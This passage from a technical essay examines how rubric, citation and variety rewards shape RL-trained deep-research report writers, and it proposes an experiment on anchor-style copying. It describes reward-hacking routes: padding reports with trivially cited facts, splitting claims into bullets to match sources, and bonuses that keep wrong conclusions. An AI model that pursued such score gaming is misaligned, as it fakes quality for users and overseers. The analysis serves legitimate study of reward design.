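*DR Tulu* bases its rubrics on search results and the policy's own reports, so unlike a fixed rubric, they can respond to a habit that appears during training. If the policy began adding the same limitations section to every report, a new criterion could penalize it. But the model that writes the criteria might instead treat the section as a sign of quality and require it.

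The published results don't show that rubrics need to change during training. *DEEPRUBRIC* reached an average of 68.3 after 140 training steps with fixed rubrics, while *DR Tulu* reached 68.2 after 1,900 steps with changing rubrics. The two projects also used different training questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of changing the rubrics.

An evolving scorer can also make reports worse. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, trained one model both to write reports and to choose the criteria for judging them. The model earned more reward for its choice of criteria when eight reports on the same question reached similar conclusions. When the researchers stopped training the report-writing role and trained only the choice of criteria, the share of valid citations fell sharply. They think the model had learned to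 choose superficial criteria that led to uniform text and discouraged citations. If they are right, rewarding consistency can cause homogenization even without an anchor.

The full method worked better, raising the share of valid citations from 36.1% to 66.2% with a Qwen model in one agent system. Across two models and two agent systems, comprehensiveness rose by 5.9 to 8.5 points while readability fell by 0.7 to 2.9. Zhu and colleagues suggest that deeper analysis and more citations made the reports harder to read. These results are evidence against the idea that policies always improve presentation first, though longer and denser reports could produce the same scores.

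### Rewards for citations

A citation check is harder to satisfy with layout alone, because the scorer compares each claim with its source. According to *DEEPRUBRIC*, *DR Tulu*'s citation precision on a science benchmark rose from 65.3 to 88.6 during reinforcement learning, and its citation recall rose from 51.6 to 73.7. Changes in headings or tone are unlikely to explain gains this large.

Citation rewards can still favor padding. Suppose a report makes 20 important claims and its sources support 18 of them, for a score of 90%. If the policy adds 20 simple background facts with correct citations, the score rises to 95%, even though the report is no more useful. Rewarding the number of supported claims instead of the percentage would favor this padding even more. A better measure would count only claims that help answer the question, but then a judge has to decide which ones do.

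A policy could also write one short bullet point per claim, because separate claims are easier to match to sources. Its citations might improve while its reasoning gets worse. A developer should therefore combine citation checks with criteria about how the evidence supports the conclusion. A length correction such as GR3 would help against padding, but not against this bullet-point format.

### Rewards for variety

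A developer can also reward variety directly by adding a bonus for reports that differ from the others in their group. Suppose there are two layouts, and the judge gives the first one $\delta$ more reward. Each report also receives a bonus of $\lambda$ times the share of reports in the other layout. If the first layout has a share $p$, its total advantage over the second is

$$\delta + \lambda(1-p) - \lambda p$$

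The policy stops shifting when this is zero, which gives

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2\lambda}$$

With a judge's preference of 0.1, a bonus strength of 0.2 leaves the favored layout at 75%, and a strength of 0.5 leaves it at 60%. At a strength of 0.1 or below, the bonus is too weak to keep the favored layout from reaching 100%.

The same formula shows how the bonus can harm quality. Suppose the two groups differ in conclusion rather than layout, and the correct conclusion earns 0.3 more. With a bonus strength of 0.5, training settles with 20% of reports giving the wrong conclusion, because the bonus they get for differing from most reports offsets their lower reward. The bonus should therefore depend on style features alone, or go only to reports that pass a check of their facts and citations.

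If the number of distinct words in a report grows with the 0.7 power of its length, doubling the length raises that number by 62%, so a bonus for distinct words would encourage longer reports. Dividing the number by length would instead encourage shorter reports, because doubling the length lowers the share of distinct words by 19%. Comparing extracts of equal length would avoid both effects, although a policy could still earn the bonus by using unusual words without changing its layout.

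A bonus for variety within groups also doesn't match style to the question. A policy could rotate through the same four templates on every topic and earn the full bonus. Its reports on law would vary widely, but with the same mix of styles as its reports on medicine. A developer would have to check variety between questions separately, and should not simply maximize it, since similar questions may need similar reports.

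### A proposed experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of an anchor's style, because either the anchors also differ in content or the training runs differ in other ways. The design proposed below is meant to isolate that effect.

A developer would start with 1,000 training questions, each with an anchor written in a template with many headings and bullet points. Editors would rewrite every anchor as continuous prose of about the same length, keeping all the claims, citations and expressions of doubt. A second team would compare the two versions claim by claim.

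The developer would then train three policies from the same starting policy. A judge would see the original anchor when marking the first policy's reports, the rewritten anchor when marking the second's, and no anchor when marking the third's. All three policies would have the same questions, criteria, search tools, saved web pages and number of training steps. Each policy's reward would be only the marks for its own reports, so the anchor could affect training only through those marks.

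Two more policies would train with a reward for word overlap with the anchors, one on each version. They would check the experiment, because a reward for overlap should cause copying if anything does. If these two policies ended up with the same style, the training was probably too short to cause copying or the style measures were too crude to detect it. Repeating each of the five training runs three times would show how much the results vary by chance.

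After training, each policy would write reports on 200 new questions. For each style feature, the developer could calculate how much of the difference between the anchors reappears in the policies:

$$C = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{a_1 - a_2}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the feature's averages in the original and rewritten anchors, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its averages in the reports of the policies trained with those anchors. A value of 0 means no copying, and 1 means the policies differ as much as the anchors do.

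Suppose the original anchors have 60% of their words in lists, the rewritten ones have 10%, and the starting policy has 20%. If the policies trained with them end at 45% and 35% respectively, $C$ is 0.2. If a policy trained without an anchor ends at 38%, the judge and the training method account for a rise of 18 points, while the original anchors add 7 points and the rewritten ones subtract 3. Someone who looked only at the first policy might wrongly attribute its entire 25-point rise to the anchor. The developer would also measure variety within and between questions.

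Experts would assess the research without knowing which policy wrote each report. Editors would put the reports into one plain format so the layout couldn't reveal the policy. Before reading any reports, the experts would list the findings a good answer to each question needs, and later count how many each report contains. They would also check a random sample of claims against the sources. A second group of readers would rate the original versions for clarity, because reformatting can hide a real benefit or weaken the reasoning.

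Checking five claims in each of 200 reports would give 1,000 claims per policy, about enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. Claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, so a somewhat larger sample would be safer.

The competing explanations predict different results for the three policies trained on the judge's marks:

| Explanation | Style | Research quality |
|---|---|---|
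| The policy copies the anchor instead of researching better | The two anchor-trained policies move towards their own anchors | Scores rise, but accuracy and coverage improve less than without an anchor |
| The policy learns style first and research later | The anchor-trained policies diverge early | Accuracy and coverage improve later in training |
| The judge's own preferences cause the change | All three policies move towards the same style | Similar with and without an anchor |
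| The anchor helps the judge recognise good research | The two anchor-trained policies have similar styles | Both beat the policy without an anchor |
| The starting policy already has a fixed style | Little change in any policy | May improve, with or without an anchor |

The experts would have to assess reports from several points in training to distinguish the first two explanations. Some results could also fit more than one row. For example, the policies might copy their anchors and still do better research than the policy without one, which would mean that the anchor changes the style without replacing research. In that case, a developer could keep the anchor for its help with judging and rewrite it in whatever style readers find most useful.
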